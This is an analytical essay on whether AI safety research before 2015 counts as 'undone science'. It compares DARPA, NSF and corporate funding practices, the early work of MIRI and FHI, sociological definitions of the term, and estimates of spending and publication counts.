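# Undone Science and the Funding of AI Safety Research

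## AI research funding and AI safety before 2015: the background

Undone science is a term from the sociology of science for research that outside groups consider worth doing but research funders leave undone. AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from causing harm, may be an example. Before 2015 very few people worked on the danger that a highly capable AI system could cause a catastrophe or escape human control, although the mathematician Norbert Wiener had written about the problem in 1960. Over the same decades governments and companies paid for a great deal of work to make AI more capable. Whether the term fits depends partly on who those funders were and how they chose projects.

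### Who paid for AI

Private money paid for the field's founding event, the Dartmouth workshop. In 1955 John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to support a summer of work on machine intelligence. His co-applicants were Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing, the foundation's officers had doubts but gave $7,500, mainly for the academics' summer salaries and expenses. The companies paid their own employees. IBM hosted McCarthy after the workshop but then lost interest in AI, and around 1960 an internal IBM report strongly opposed broad support for the field.

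The US Air Force paid for almost all of the Logic Theorist, a 1956 theorem-proving program that many regard as the first successful AI program. In 1962 the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (now DARPA), opened an office for computing, and the agency provided most US funding for AI from the 1960s through the 1990s. *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016), a study that draws on interviews with researchers, cites an estimate that military sources provided 75% of American AI funding between 1964 and 1974.

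Companies now dominate AI research. In 2021 the US government spent $1.5 billion on academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By 2024, 90% of notable AI models came from industry. Anyone who blames funders' habits for missing research therefore has to specify which funders and which decade they mean.

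### How money becomes research

The US Department of Defense created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in 1958, partly in response to Sputnik, the first Soviet satellite. The agency became DARPA when "Defense" was added to its name in 1972. The Clinton administration removed the word in 1993, and Congress restored it in 1996. DARPA works through about 100 programme managers and has no laboratories of its own. The managers come from universities, companies or elsewhere in government and usually stay three to five years.

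The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021) describes how these managers work. A manager develops an idea for a programme and must get approval from an office director and DARPA's director. The agency then invites bids, mainly through Broad Agency Announcements (open invitations to propose ways of solving a stated problem) and requests for proposals, the two routes listed on DARPA's *Contract Management* page in 2012, and the winning bidders sign contracts. Companies did 62% of the work by value in 2020 and universities 18%. The manager sets milestones before the work starts, measures progress against them, and can stop a project early and move its money elsewhere. Managers may ask outside experts to review the bids, but they do not have to.

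DARPA tells prospective recruits on its *Program Managers* web page that every success "begins as an idea seeded by a program manager". This is recruitment copy, but it fits the procedure. A subject gets DARPA money when one well-placed person wants it and two superiors agree. Subjects without such a champion go unfunded, but even odd ones can get money if they have one. In the 1970s the agency paid for research into telepathy as a means of espionage.

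The National Science Foundation (NSF), which Congress established in 1950, works in nearly the opposite way. It supports basic research and education in the sciences and engineering, medicine excepted, and the idea for a project normally comes from the researcher who wants to do it. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation* (2015) describes the route from idea to grant:

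1. The researcher, usually at a university, submits a proposal, and NSF staff check that it is complete and follows the rules.
2. A program director, who is a specialist in the subject, sends it to three or more outside experts. They judge its "intellectual merit" (could it advance knowledge?) and its "broader impacts" (could it benefit society?).
3. The program director weighs the reviews alongside other current proposals and the projects the NSF already supports, then makes a recommendation.
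4. A division director typically takes the final decision on the science.
5. The budget office checks the finances and issues the grant.

The NSF receives about 50,000 proposals each year and funds between 20% and 25% of them. Its program directors may depart from the reviewers' advice, but the Congressional Research Service notes that, unlike DARPA's managers, they generally choose mainly by the reviewers' rankings. An applicant therefore needs the good opinion of other specialists rather than a champion inside the agency. This matters a lot to American computer scientists because the NSF provides at least half of all federal money for basic computer science research at universities. Someone who wanted to study a question with no military or commercial use had few other sources of funding.

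The NSF followed that procedure before 2015 but has since loosened it. In a memorandum to its staff, the NSF (2025) cut the minimum number of reviews from three to two, let an employee write one of them when outside reviewers cannot be found, and allowed awards without a panel discussion. It cited a smaller workforce and a backlog from a government shutdown. In January 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* listed current and proposed cuts to the agency's staff and funding among the issues before Congress.

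A corporate laboratory does not need contracts or grants, because the company pays researchers a salary and directs their work to varying degrees. Spector, Norvig and Petrov (2012) described this arrangement at their own company in *Google's Hybrid Approach to Research*. Research there was meant to bring users practical benefits "within a few years at most". Teams usually wrote production or near-production code from the first day, and the same people often took an idea from experiment to running service. Google also took on longer projects, but tried to split them into short, measurable steps that might each have commercial value. Spector, Norvig and Petrov conceded that this approach was "probably more conducive to incremental research", but cited the company's self-driving car project as evidence that it could also support larger departures from existing work.

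Other laboratories give their staff much more freedom. *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* describes groups that pursue their own agenda with little or no oversight from managers, though this freedom may last only as long as the parent company makes enough profit elsewhere. A safety project inside a company therefore needs either to improve a product or to have an employer rich enough not to require it.

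### Two meanings of "AI safety"

How much safety research these funders neglected depends on what counts as safety research. In the narrow sense, AI safety is research done explicitly to prevent catastrophe or loss of control from very capable AI. One example is research on how to build a program that can reason reliably about a copy of itself or a very similar program. This would matter a good deal if the program could one day rewrite itself or design its successor.

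In the broad sense, AI safety covers all research on making AI and automated systems reliable, verifiable, secure and harmless. Verification research, for example, develops ways to prove that a system has certain formal properties, such as that a train controller will never open two conflicting routes at once. An engineer can spend a career on such proofs without considering machines more intelligent than people.

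The narrow and broad senses differ in purpose but often not in method. In 2015 Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar published a paper on self-referential reasoning at Interactive Theorem Proving, an ordinary academic conference on software for checking proofs. The paper was part of a research programme that falls squarely under the narrow sense, but the same mathematics would count only in the broad sense if it had been done for a different purpose.

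Lists of research topics mix the two as well. Early in 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation with $10 million from Elon Musk to give away, invited proposals on AI safety. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that was then deciding whether to enter the field, recorded the technical topics:

- verification, or whether the builders built the system right;
- validity, or whether they built the right system, one without unwanted behaviour that its formal requirements fail to rule out;
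- security against deliberate manipulation;
- control, meaning how people can keep meaningful control of a system once it is running.

Computer scientists had long worked on verification and security for reasons other than AI safety. In the narrow sense, AI safety is mainly concerned with controlling a very capable system.

How small the field looks before 2015 depends largely on how broadly "AI safety" is defined. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) counted only organisations working explicitly to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, meaning the risk that AI far more intelligent than people ends humanity or ruins its future. It left out mainstream work on verification and control, whose relevance and budgets are much harder to assess. By this measure, two small organisations did almost all the world's AI safety work in 2014. A broader count would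 include whole branches of computer science and engineering. People who say that AI safety hardly existed before 2015 and people who say that it was decades old can therefore both be right, and they often misunderstand each other because they define the term differently.

### MIRI and FHI

One of the two organisations was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in the United States. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, its official purpose at first was to build a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, and the investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn were key funders of the early field. For years the institute mainly wrote for the public, tried to influence intellectuals and co-hosted a conference, the Singularity Summit. In 2013 it took its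 present name and turned to technical research, most of it highly theoretical.

MIRI worked outside mainstream academia, and outsiders found its work hard to judge. Open Philanthropy assessed it in 2016. The reviewers credited MIRI with writing in depth about value alignment, the problem of giving a machine goals that match human interests, as early as 2001, when few others paid attention to it. But they had strong reservations about its technical research, and recommended a grant of $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year they had considered.

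The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005 with money from James Martin, a benefactor of the university. In its first years FHI had three salaried researchers besides its director, and much of their work concerned the ethics of human enhancement. AI safety became a major focus only around 2010 and 2011. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012.

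In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) writes that academic funders prefer research with high prestige, "a known track record, a clear target, and a clear disciplinary home", and that FHI began with none of these. Staff sometimes worked on less relevant topics to bring in money. Sandberg worked at FHI for most of its existence and warns that his history is not unbiased, but the early record partly supports his account. The institute's first major project had European Union funding and was about human enhancement, so public funders were willing to pay FHI, but not at that stage for work on AI.

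### The claim under test

The claim is that AI safety research in the narrow sense was missing before 2015 because of how institutions funded AI, and that philanthropists later changed which questions researchers studied.

The institutional explanation holds only if somebody wanted AI safety research, researchers could have done it with the methods of the time, and the habits of DARPA, the NSF and companies kept it from being funded. The obvious rival explanation is that most AI researchers thought the danger remote or silly. If so, few of them would have asked for money to study it, and funders would have had little to turn down. The two explanations are especially hard to separate at the NSF, because its reviewers come from the same profession as the sceptics. At DARPA, a single convinced manager could in principle have funded the work despite the sceptics, so the absence of a programme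 there needs its own explanation.

The part about philanthropy needs different evidence. New money nearly always produces more research, so showing that it changed the questions requires comparing what people studied before and after it came, and asking whether they would have moved to the new topics anyway as AI improved.

### Timeline, 1956–2026

| Year | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1956 | The Dartmouth summer project launches AI as a field, with money from the Rockefeller Foundation and industry. |
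| 1958 | The Department of Defense creates ARPA, later DARPA. |
| 1960 | Norbert Wiener publishes "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation". |
| 1962 | ARPA opens its computing office. |
| 1965 | The statistician I. J. Good describes an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. |
| 2000 | The Singularity Institute, later MIRI, begins work. |
| 2005 | FHI opens at Oxford. |
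| 2011 | FHI holds its first conference explicitly on AI. |
| 2013 | The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI and turns to technical research. |
| 2014 | Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*. |
| 2015 | Researchers meet in Puerto Rico and sign an open letter on AI; the Future of Life Institute awards its first grants. |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy makes AI risk a focus area; the Center for Human-Compatible AI opens at Berkeley. |
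| 2017 | Open Philanthropy grants $30 million to OpenAI. |
| 2023 | The British and American governments set up AI safety institutes. |
| 2024 | FHI closes on 16 April. |
| 2025 | The NSF lowers its minimum number of reviews from three to two. |
| 2026 | Congress debates the NSF's budget while the agency faces cuts to staff and funding. |

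## What "undone science" means

Sociologists have used the term "undone science" in several senses since 2002, and AI safety before 2015 fits some of them better than others.

### How the term developed

In *Why Science Does Not Know*, a 2021 history of the study of scientific ignorance, Wehling dates research on undone science to about 2007. That year the American sociologist David Hess published *Alternative Pathways in Science and Industry*, a book about social movements and technology. But in *Mobilized Publics, Science, and Technology*, an annotated list of his own publications, Hess says the idea was first discussed in a 2002 paper he wrote with three colleagues.

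In *Science Studies and Activism*, Woodhouse, Hess and colleagues (2002) urged scholars of science to examine projects that nobody had begun. They described undone science as socially relevant research that few people pursue, "often because there is no group with both money and interest" in it. One of their examples was nonviolent defence, in which a population resists an invader through strikes, boycotts and refusal to cooperate. A country that relied on it would want communication networks that an aggressor could not easily shut down, and farms and power supplies that could withstand disruption. Woodhouse and colleagues blamed the lack of research into such systems on the standard assumption that defence means military defence. Their other examples were less toxic industrial chemistry and alternative treatments for disease.

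The 2002 version did not require a movement to be asking for the research. The paper also conceded a difficulty that remains today, which is that nobody can prove a field is unbalanced because nobody can calculate the correct balance of research.

Movements became central in Hess's 2007 book. He was concerned with missing knowledge that could have helped a movement confront an industrial or political elite whose policies, in the movement's view, did not benefit most people. The standard definition followed in Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010), in *Undone Science*, an article with six authors, Hess among them. Its exact words, in order, are:

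- the subject: "areas of research"
- who picks it out: "identified by social movements and other civil society organizations"
- on what grounds: "as having potentially broad social benefit"
- what has become of it: "that are left unfunded, incomplete, or generally ignored".

The article's abstract has a looser wording. There, movements only "often" identify the research as worthwhile, and the broad benefit has dropped out.

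Frickel and colleagues expected such gaps because research is expensive and elites set the agendas of both public and private funders. As a result, they argued, knowledge tends to follow the assumptions and interests of privileged groups. They stressed that this is only a tendency, because funders differ, elites disagree among themselves, and researchers can finish some projects without a grant.

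Hess changed the definition again in his 2016 book *Undone Science*. He called undone science a "systematically produced absence of knowledge" that movements and other mobilised publics consider potentially valuable "for achieving their goals". This definition requires the research to serve the movement's goals but leaves open whether it would benefit everyone else. Hess also used the word "counterpublic" for an organised group that disputes the official or elite view of what serves the public. A counterpublic can include scientists, and Hess describes some who join advocacy organisations and citizens to identify undone science and look for ways to get it done.

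Raza, in *Science as Social Struggle*, criticized Hess's book for tracing undone science to inequality but treating capitalism as mere background. Bell (2021), in *Symposium*, argued that scholars of undone science had overlooked feminist work from the 1970s and 1980s on the same problem. Her own research on the drug DES is a good example. Doctors prescribed DES to prevent miscarriage, and it later caused cancer and infertility in some of the daughters of the women who took it. From the 1970s a movement of those daughters and their mothers drew attention to the harm, and by the 1990s it had helped direct a new research agenda.

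### Four case studies

The 2010 article rests on four separate studies, each by a different co-author.

Jeff Howard studied a dispute about chlorine in the Great Lakes region. He interviewed 27 people, including regulators, campaigners and industrial chemists, and read reports, press coverage and testimony to Congress. In the early 1990s Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, an American and Canadian advisory body, wanted industry to give up most uses of chlorine. They thought regulators should presume that the whole class of chlorinated chemicals was dangerous. The industry and the regulators wanted proof of harm for each chemical individually.

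Howard found that each way of thinking supported certain research and left out a matching line of research. He called these done and undone pairs "dyads":

| Way of thinking | Research it supports | Matching research it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge each chemical by its proven risk | Case-by-case identification of harmful chlorine chemicals | A systematic search for all the harmful ones |
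| Judge each chemical by its proven risk | Development of chlorine chemicals | Development of alternatives without chlorine |
| Presume the whole class dangerous | Development of alternatives without chlorine | Case-by-case identification of chlorine chemicals that are both essential and safe |

Chemists could have developed alternatives to chlorine, but they lacked money and a sizeable group of researchers devoted to the work. Systematically testing chlorinated substances, however, was undoable science, meaning research that people call for but nobody can carry out with the methods or resources available. Industry had released tens of thousands of these substances, perhaps hundreds of thousands, and no agency had the money or the technical means to test them all. Howard saw calling for such research as a trap, because anyone who demands more tests on individual chemicals tacitly supports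 a one-at-a-time system that cannot handle so many. The campaigners gave up in the mid-1990s.

Gwen Ottinger worked as a technical volunteer for two environmental groups, one in California and one in Louisiana, between 2001 and 2003. She also interviewed more than 50 activists, residents, regulators and industry representatives. People living beside refineries and chemical plants were sampling the air with cheap home-made devices called buckets. A bucket takes in air for a few minutes, so a resident can sample the air when an accident is at its worst. Regulators who wanted a broad picture of air quality sampled for 24 hours every sixth day.

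Both sides analysed their samples by the same federally specified method, which gave the residents' results some credibility with experts. In Norco, Louisiana, Shell began an extensive monitoring programme after residents found very high concentrations of toxic compounds. But the state's legal limits were averages over eight hours or a year. When activists announced in 2001 that benzene near one refinery had reached 29 times the limit, experts could reply that a sample taken over a few minutes had no bearing on such an average. Standards therefore helped the residents' data gain credibility but also gave experts a reason to dismiss it. Ottinger's case also shows that research can go ahead without answering the question that prompted it. The residents wanted to know whether short peaks of pollution made them ill, but Shell's programme measured long-term averages.

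Sahra Gibbon did fieldwork inside a leading British breast cancer research charity from 1999 to 2001 and again in 2005 and 2006, with more than 45 interviews and five focus groups. Very few of the women involved wanted any influence over the charity's research, even though breast cancer activism had become large. They raised money for genetics and trusted the scientists to spend it well, and one doubted that "laypeople can make a significant contribution to what we should study". Only a marginal part of the wider movement pressed for research on environmental causes of the disease. Members of a movement may therefore disagree about what research is undone, and its most prominent organisations may side with the scientists.

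Joanna Kempner studied research that scientists avoid because they consider it taboo, too contentious or politically sensitive. After ten pilot interviews, she and her colleagues interviewed 41 researchers at prestigious American universities by telephone in 2002 and 2003, in fields from neuroscience to sociology. Formal rules explained only part of what these scientists avoided. More often they had learned the limits when somebody attacked their own work or a colleague's. One researcher worked only with mice and fruit flies, not primates, for fear of animal rights activists. Alcohol researchers wanted to test whether alcoholics could learn to drink in moderation, but such trials had become politically risky because Alcoholics Anonymous had succeeded in defining treatment as lifelong abstinence. Movements can stop research as well as ask for it, and a field can drop a subject even when its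 funding has hardly changed. Kempner chose her fields to find the range of such experiences, so her interviews cannot show how common they are.

### Five conditions

Three of the four cases concern health and the environment, and Frickel and colleagues said that they could not settle whether the idea carries over to other sciences. Nor did they offer a checklist. To test it on a new field, one has to reconstruct the conditions from their definition, their theory and their cases. There are five in this reconstruction:

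1. The research is absent, because nobody funds it or because researchers have left it unfinished or ignored it.
2. A group outside the scientific elite asks for it.
3. Researchers could do it with existing methods if somebody paid for it.
4. Institutions, such as funders, companies or regulators, explain why it is absent.
5. It would potentially bring a broad benefit.

Whether research on a subject is absent depends on where one looks. *Ecology's inattention to the city*, a study of a gap in ecological research, points out that a subject can be absent only relative to a particular body of work or community of researchers. Whether AI safety research counts as absent can therefore depend on whether "AI safety" is used in its narrow or broad sense.

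Read strictly, the definition could exclude the most neglected subjects, because it requires somebody to ask for the missing research. Howard thought that important gaps could stay hidden until someone challenged the dominant view. If institutions hide a gap well enough, nobody will ask. Without the requirement, though, any question that nobody has studied would qualify.

The doability condition is the most disputable of the five. Frickel and colleagues treated undoable science as a kind of undone science. Wehling reports that Hess also did not require the research to be doable, at least not soon enough to matter for political action. There is still good reason to keep the condition when explaining a gap, because funders' habits did not prevent research that nobody could have done.

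Showing that institutions caused the absence of research is usually the hardest part. A field can have powerful funders and a missing subject without the funders being the reason it is missing, and Kempner's scientists dropped topics for reasons that had little to do with grants. But influence from funders can also look like free choice. In an ethnographic study that Wehling describes, June Jeon found that scientists readily abandoned a topic when its funding ran out. They told themselves that a mature scientist is always open to new challenges, which hid the financial pressure. Asking researchers why they never worked on a subject may therefore not reveal whether institutions were the cause.

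The definition requires only that the research be "potentially" beneficial, as judged by the movement. This condition excludes research that would help only a few people, but it does not require proof that the movement is right.

### Related ideas

Several older and newer terms overlap with undone science. The sociologist Robert Merton, in *Three Fragments From a Sociologist's Notebooks* (1987), defined "specified ignorance" as openly recognising a gap that scientists must fill before they can learn more. A list of open problems at the end of a scientific paper is a simple example. Scientists draw up such lists for their own field's purposes, whereas undone science starts from what outsiders need, which may be something no scientist has listed.

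Matthias Gross, another sociologist, distinguished nonknowledge, the known gaps that people think worth filling, from negative knowledge, which a group considers dangerous or not worth pursuing. In *The unknown in process* he criticised classifications of ignorance that branch like a tree and neglect the connections between branches. Undone science is an example of such a connection, because the same gap can be both kinds. Frickel and colleagues suggested that environmental causes of breast cancer were undone science to a marginal group of advocates and negative knowledge to most others. Before 2015, one person could likewise have thought research on uncontrollable AI urgent while another thought it a waste of time.

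The historian Robert Proctor called the study of how ignorance comes about "agnotology." According to Wehling, most research under that name has dealt with ignorance that people create on purpose. From the 1950s to the 1990s, for example, tobacco companies tried to discredit existing research so that the link between smoking and lung cancer would look unproven. Undone science, by contrast, is research that is missing, whether or not anyone intended that. Proctor's earlier book *Cancer Wars* (1995) came closer to Hess's idea, because it also examined what cancer researchers did not study and funders did not support.

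The concept of neglectedness comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Neglectedness measures how few resources a problem receives relative to what it could use, and Open Philanthropy has used it to choose causes. A problem can be neglected even if no movement demands research on it and no institution is to blame. Effective altruists separately judge how much good a solution would do and how feasible it is. Neglectedness therefore bears on only the first of the five conditions for undone science.

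Rare diseases show how a subject can move from one category to the other. *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)*, an article on civil society and technology, reports that mainstream medical and pharmaceutical research long neglected them before patient associations won them medical, political and public attention. The 2010 definition fits these diseases only once the patients had organised, even though the neglect began earlier.

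A problem can be extremely neglected without being undone science. Suppose that a soil fungus will start to destroy rice roots in about forty years. Two botanists have noticed it and study it at weekends. For a few million dollars, plant breeders could develop a resistant variety and protect the food of billions of people. No farmers' union or charity has heard of the fungus, the botanists have never applied for a grant, and no funder has a rule or habit that would have counted against an application. This is not undone science, because nobody outside the laboratory has asked for the research and no institution has blocked it.

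Suppose a farmers' union hears of the fungus and asks the agriculture ministry to pay for the breeding work. The ministry refuses because it funds research only on pests that already damage crops. The problem is as neglected as before, but the breeding work is now undone science. If breeders had known no way to make rice resistant, the union would have been asking for undoable science.

In a harder version, the ministry sends the proposal to plant scientists, who conclude that the fungus is harmless. If better evidence would have changed their minds, the work is missing because of a scientific disagreement. But if they would have rejected any proposal about a threat forty years away, whatever the evidence, the ministry's way of choosing projects is at least partly to blame, even though the rejection letter might read the same.

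### A wider meaning for computer science

Computer scientists have recently adopted the term and broadened it. In *What is 'undone computer science'?*, the introduction to a special issue of *Philosophia Scientiæ*, Enguehard, Munch-Maccagnoni and Naibo (2026) quoted the 2010 definition but argued that the idea should extend beyond the study of social movements. The journal's call for papers, *Undone Computer Science*, covered questions that researchers leave aside "for various reasons, yet demonstrably worthy of exploration". It mentioned civil society as the original source of such questions, with the free software movement as an example from computing, but contributors did not have to point to any movement.

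Enguehard and colleagues argue that research can go undone without a conflict between a movement and an elite. They cite Sara Hooker's work on the "hardware lottery." Manufacturers developed graphics chips for video games, which later turned out to suit deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. Ideas that needed different hardware had less chance of success, whatever their merits. Dominant theories and methods can have a similar effect when researchers trained in them do not notice what they leave out.

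The four articles in the issue show how far the wider meaning reaches:

- Saint-Germier, Matuszewski and Bevilacqua discuss "shallow" machine learning, which needs much less data and computing power than deep learning. In one application, users teach a program which sounds should go with which gestures.
- Quinton and Stefani propose research on digital tools for a society that deliberately shrinks its economy.
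- Depaz asks why software engineers study how to make systems larger but rarely how to make them smaller.
- Hermans argues that accounts of computer science as a discipline neglect people and their social interactions.

None of these is about catastrophic risk from AI. *The indirect rebound effects of AI as undone science* (Lacroux, Bugeau and Ligozat, 2026), presented at a related conference in Luxembourg in March 2026, does apply the term to AI. It concerns indirect rebound effects, in which people spend their savings from a more efficient technology on other goods and services, which cancels some of the benefit.

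Enguehard and colleagues proposed a second meaning, in which computer science itself is undone. Its practitioners have not settled whether it is a science or a branch of engineering, or how much it depends on the humanities and social sciences. Computer scientists who study these questions often get little recognition from their colleagues, who regard the work as a job for philosophers or sociologists.

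The best argument for the wider meaning is that specialists may notice a gap long before any campaign exists. The special issue's editors wanted to bring out questions that researchers had discussed only in conference corridors because their fields considered the questions illegitimate. The 2010 definition does not clearly cover a good question raised by a lone computer scientist without a movement behind it.

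But the wider meaning also makes the label much easier to apply. Any researcher can call a favourite topic undone, and it is unclear who decides what is "demonstrably worthy". The few people who worked on AI safety before 2015 thought their subject was important and overlooked, so it would qualify almost automatically under the wider meaning. It might not qualify under the 2010 definition, which requires both a group outside the scientific elite that asked for the research and an institution that kept it from happening.

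## How much AI safety research existed before 2015

By one estimate, people working explicitly to prevent a catastrophe from superintelligent AI spent $1.75 million worldwide in 2014. That year, the US government alone spent $208 million on making software and automated systems dependable. Undone science is research that hasn't been done, and of these two areas, only the work on superintelligent AI was small enough to come close to that description.

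### Spending in the narrow sense

The $1.75 million figure comes from Sebastian Farquhar, who published it on the blog of the Centre for Effective Altruism. AI Impacts republished it in February 2017. Farquhar counted projects that described themselves as AI safety work, or that people in the field named to him. Where only part of an organisation's work qualified, he estimated the share from its list of projects. He also booked money in the year when the work took place, so nearly all the money that the Future of Life Institute awarded in 2015 appears under 2016 or later. He entered only $0.13 million of it, for a strategy research centre, under 2015. His estimates, in millions of dollars, were:

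| Type of work | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical research at universities | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.22 |
| Technical research at companies | 0.00 | 0.70 | 1.60 |
| Technical research at non-profits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 |
| Strategy (how society should handle advanced AI) | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 |
| Ethics, outreach and training in rationality | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 |

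In 2014, MIRI accounted for all $0.95 million spent on technical research, and FHI for all $0.80 million spent on strategy. The total nearly doubled in 2015. MIRI's spending grew by $0.7 million, safety researchers at DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI added about the same amount, and the Future of Life Institute's grants contributed very little. By 2016, more than 50 organisations had some kind of AI safety programme.

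The zero for universities in 2014 is partly a result of how Farquhar classified budgets. FHI was part of Oxford University and did a little technical work, but he counted its entire budget as strategy. The zero therefore means that he knew of no university group outside FHI with a budget for the subject.

Several of the other numbers are uncertain, as Farquhar warned. He guessed how much time company researchers spent on safety from conversations with some of them and with outsiders, and assumed that each full-time researcher cost $300,000 a year. When someone left a lightly funded non-profit for a company, the recorded spending on their work could rise about tenfold even if they did no more research. This inflates the growth after 2014 more than it affects the 2014 figure. Farquhar also said he might have missed organisations. Because he drew up the list in early 2017, a group that had worked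 on the problem in 2014 and then given up could easily be missing. The Future of Life Institute, whose grants produced some of the growth he found, paid for the research project behind the estimate.

Even if Farquhar found only a fifth of the money, the narrow field still spent little in 2014, less than $9 million.

### Next to the NSF's budget for computing

Whether $1.75 million is small depends on what one compares it with. The most natural yardstick is the NSF's computing directorate, which by its own account supplied about 89% of federal money for basic computer science research at American universities. According to the NSF's *Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE)*, a chapter of the agency's 2016 budget request, the directorate spent $892.60 million in the 2014 fiscal year. Its division for Information and Intelligent Systems, which funds most of the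 NSF's AI research, spent $184.87 million of that. The comparison is then simple division:

- $1.75 million ÷ $184.87 million ≈ 0.95%
- $1.75 million ÷ $892.60 million ≈ 0.2%

The narrow field's worldwide spending was slightly less than 1% of one division's budget at one American agency. That division's budget grew by $8.6 million from 2013 to 2014, about five times what the field spent. The directorate's average research grant was worth about $199,000 a year, so $1.75 million would have paid for just under nine such grants for a year. The directorate made 1,407 new research grants in 2014.

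The division is a broad stand-in for AI because it also funds work on databases, online learning and how people use computers. Only one of its three core programmes, Robust Intelligence, is mainly about AI. AI Impacts quotes a rough calculation by Muehlhauser and Sinick, who assumed that each programme received a third of the division's money in 2011. The same assumption for 2014 gives Robust Intelligence about $62 million. The narrow field's spending was about 2.8% of that, which is three times the first ratio but still tiny.

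These ratios only compare sizes. The $1.75 million was not part of the NSF's computing budget, so the 0.2% is not the share of that budget that went to safety. The ratios would be the same whether the NSF had spent nothing or $50 million on AI safety in 2014.

### Spending in the broad sense

The NSF did spend a good deal on safety in the broad sense. Federal agencies coordinate their computing research through the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) programme, which reported their spending under eight headings, none of which was AI. One was "High Confidence Software and Systems", which NITRD (2015) defined as research on the engineering, verification, assurance and certification of complex computing systems, including those that control physical machinery. These systems had to interact safely with people, even in "changing environments and unforeseen conditions".

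Agencies spent $208.4 million under this heading in the 2014 fiscal year, about 5% of the programme's $3,885.6 million and 119 times Farquhar's figure for the narrow field:

| Agency | High-confidence software, 2014 ($ million) |
| --- | --- |
| National Science Foundation | 87.2 |
| Department of Defense, excluding DARPA | 56.4 |
| National Institutes of Health | 24.0 |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | 13.9 |
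| NASA | 13.5 |
| Department of Energy | 7.5 |
| DARPA | 4.5 |
| Department of Transportation | 1.5 |

NITRD (2005) had already listed this heading, with the aim of making safety-critical systems in aviation, health care, defence and infrastructure safe and reliable at an affordable cost.

Most of the work concerned machines that nobody would call intelligent. The Food and Drug Administration wanted ways to prove that the software in medical devices was safe, and NASA studied air traffic control. But some of it came close to the narrow sense of AI safety. In its plans for 2015 and 2016, the Air Force Research Laboratory proposed to study autonomous systems too complex to verify in advance. Its proposal, which could almost have come from someone worried about losing control of a very capable AI, was to monitor such a system while it runs, predict when it is about to do something undesired,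 and limit the damage.

The $208.4 million is still a poor measure of broad-sense safety, because it includes work that has little to do with safety and omits relevant research that agencies filed elsewhere. The NSF's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD)*, another chapter of the 2016 request, lists models of brain function and access to digital fossil collections among the items the agency paid for under this heading. DARPA put only $4.5 million under high-confidence software but $265.3 million under cybersecurity, where NITRD listed DARPA's programme on high-assurance military systems. But even if half of the $208.4 million were irrelevant, the remainder would be about 60 times the narrow field's spending.

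### Counting papers

Counting publications is a second way to measure a field, and it can capture work that had no separate budget. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched three databases for papers published from 1985 to 2019 on topics such as robustness, explainability, fairness and value alignment. They adjusted their search terms until about 90% of a sample of the results were relevant. They found that research activity rose markedly from 2015. Work on AI ethics had grown steadily since 2003 and much faster since 2010, while there was hardly any work on AI policy before 2018.

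This supports the view that the field was small before 2015, but the evidence has a large gap. Juric and colleagues left out research on verification, one of the oldest parts of AI safety in the broad sense, because they could not find search terms that reliably picked it out. They also noted that the number of journals and conferences grew over the period, which would raise the count for almost any subject.

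The large federal budgets for dependable software seem to have produced little research on the safety of AI in particular. *A Systematic Literature Review about the impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) found 59 papers on the safety of autonomous vehicles, a field where one would expect engineers to have started early. The oldest dates from 1987, there was one a year from 2003 to 2005, and only 13 appeared before 2014. The search required AI, safety and autonomous vehicles to occur together, so it will have missed papers that described the same work in other words. Still, the result suggests a middle ground between the narrow and broad senses of AI safety research. Engineers had decades of experience checking conventional software but apparently much less with systems that learn.

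The strongest case that AI safety is a wide field comes from Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They object to the habit of treating AI safety as the study of existential risk, because it excludes researchers who work on safety for other reasons and puts off people who doubt the risk. To find out what the field contains, they reviewed its mostly peer-reviewed literature:

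1. In November 2023 they searched two databases, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers whose title, abstract or keywords combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The papers also had to mention some stage in a system's life, from design to removal. This gave 2,666 papers.
2. They started from 11 influential papers and followed citations to others that the search had missed, which added 117.
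3. They read titles and abstracts, then full texts. They dropped papers that were not mainly about AI, did not give the need for safe AI as a motivation, or applied only to one very specific use. This left 383.
4. They sorted the 383 by the kind of risk each one addressed and the kind of method it used.

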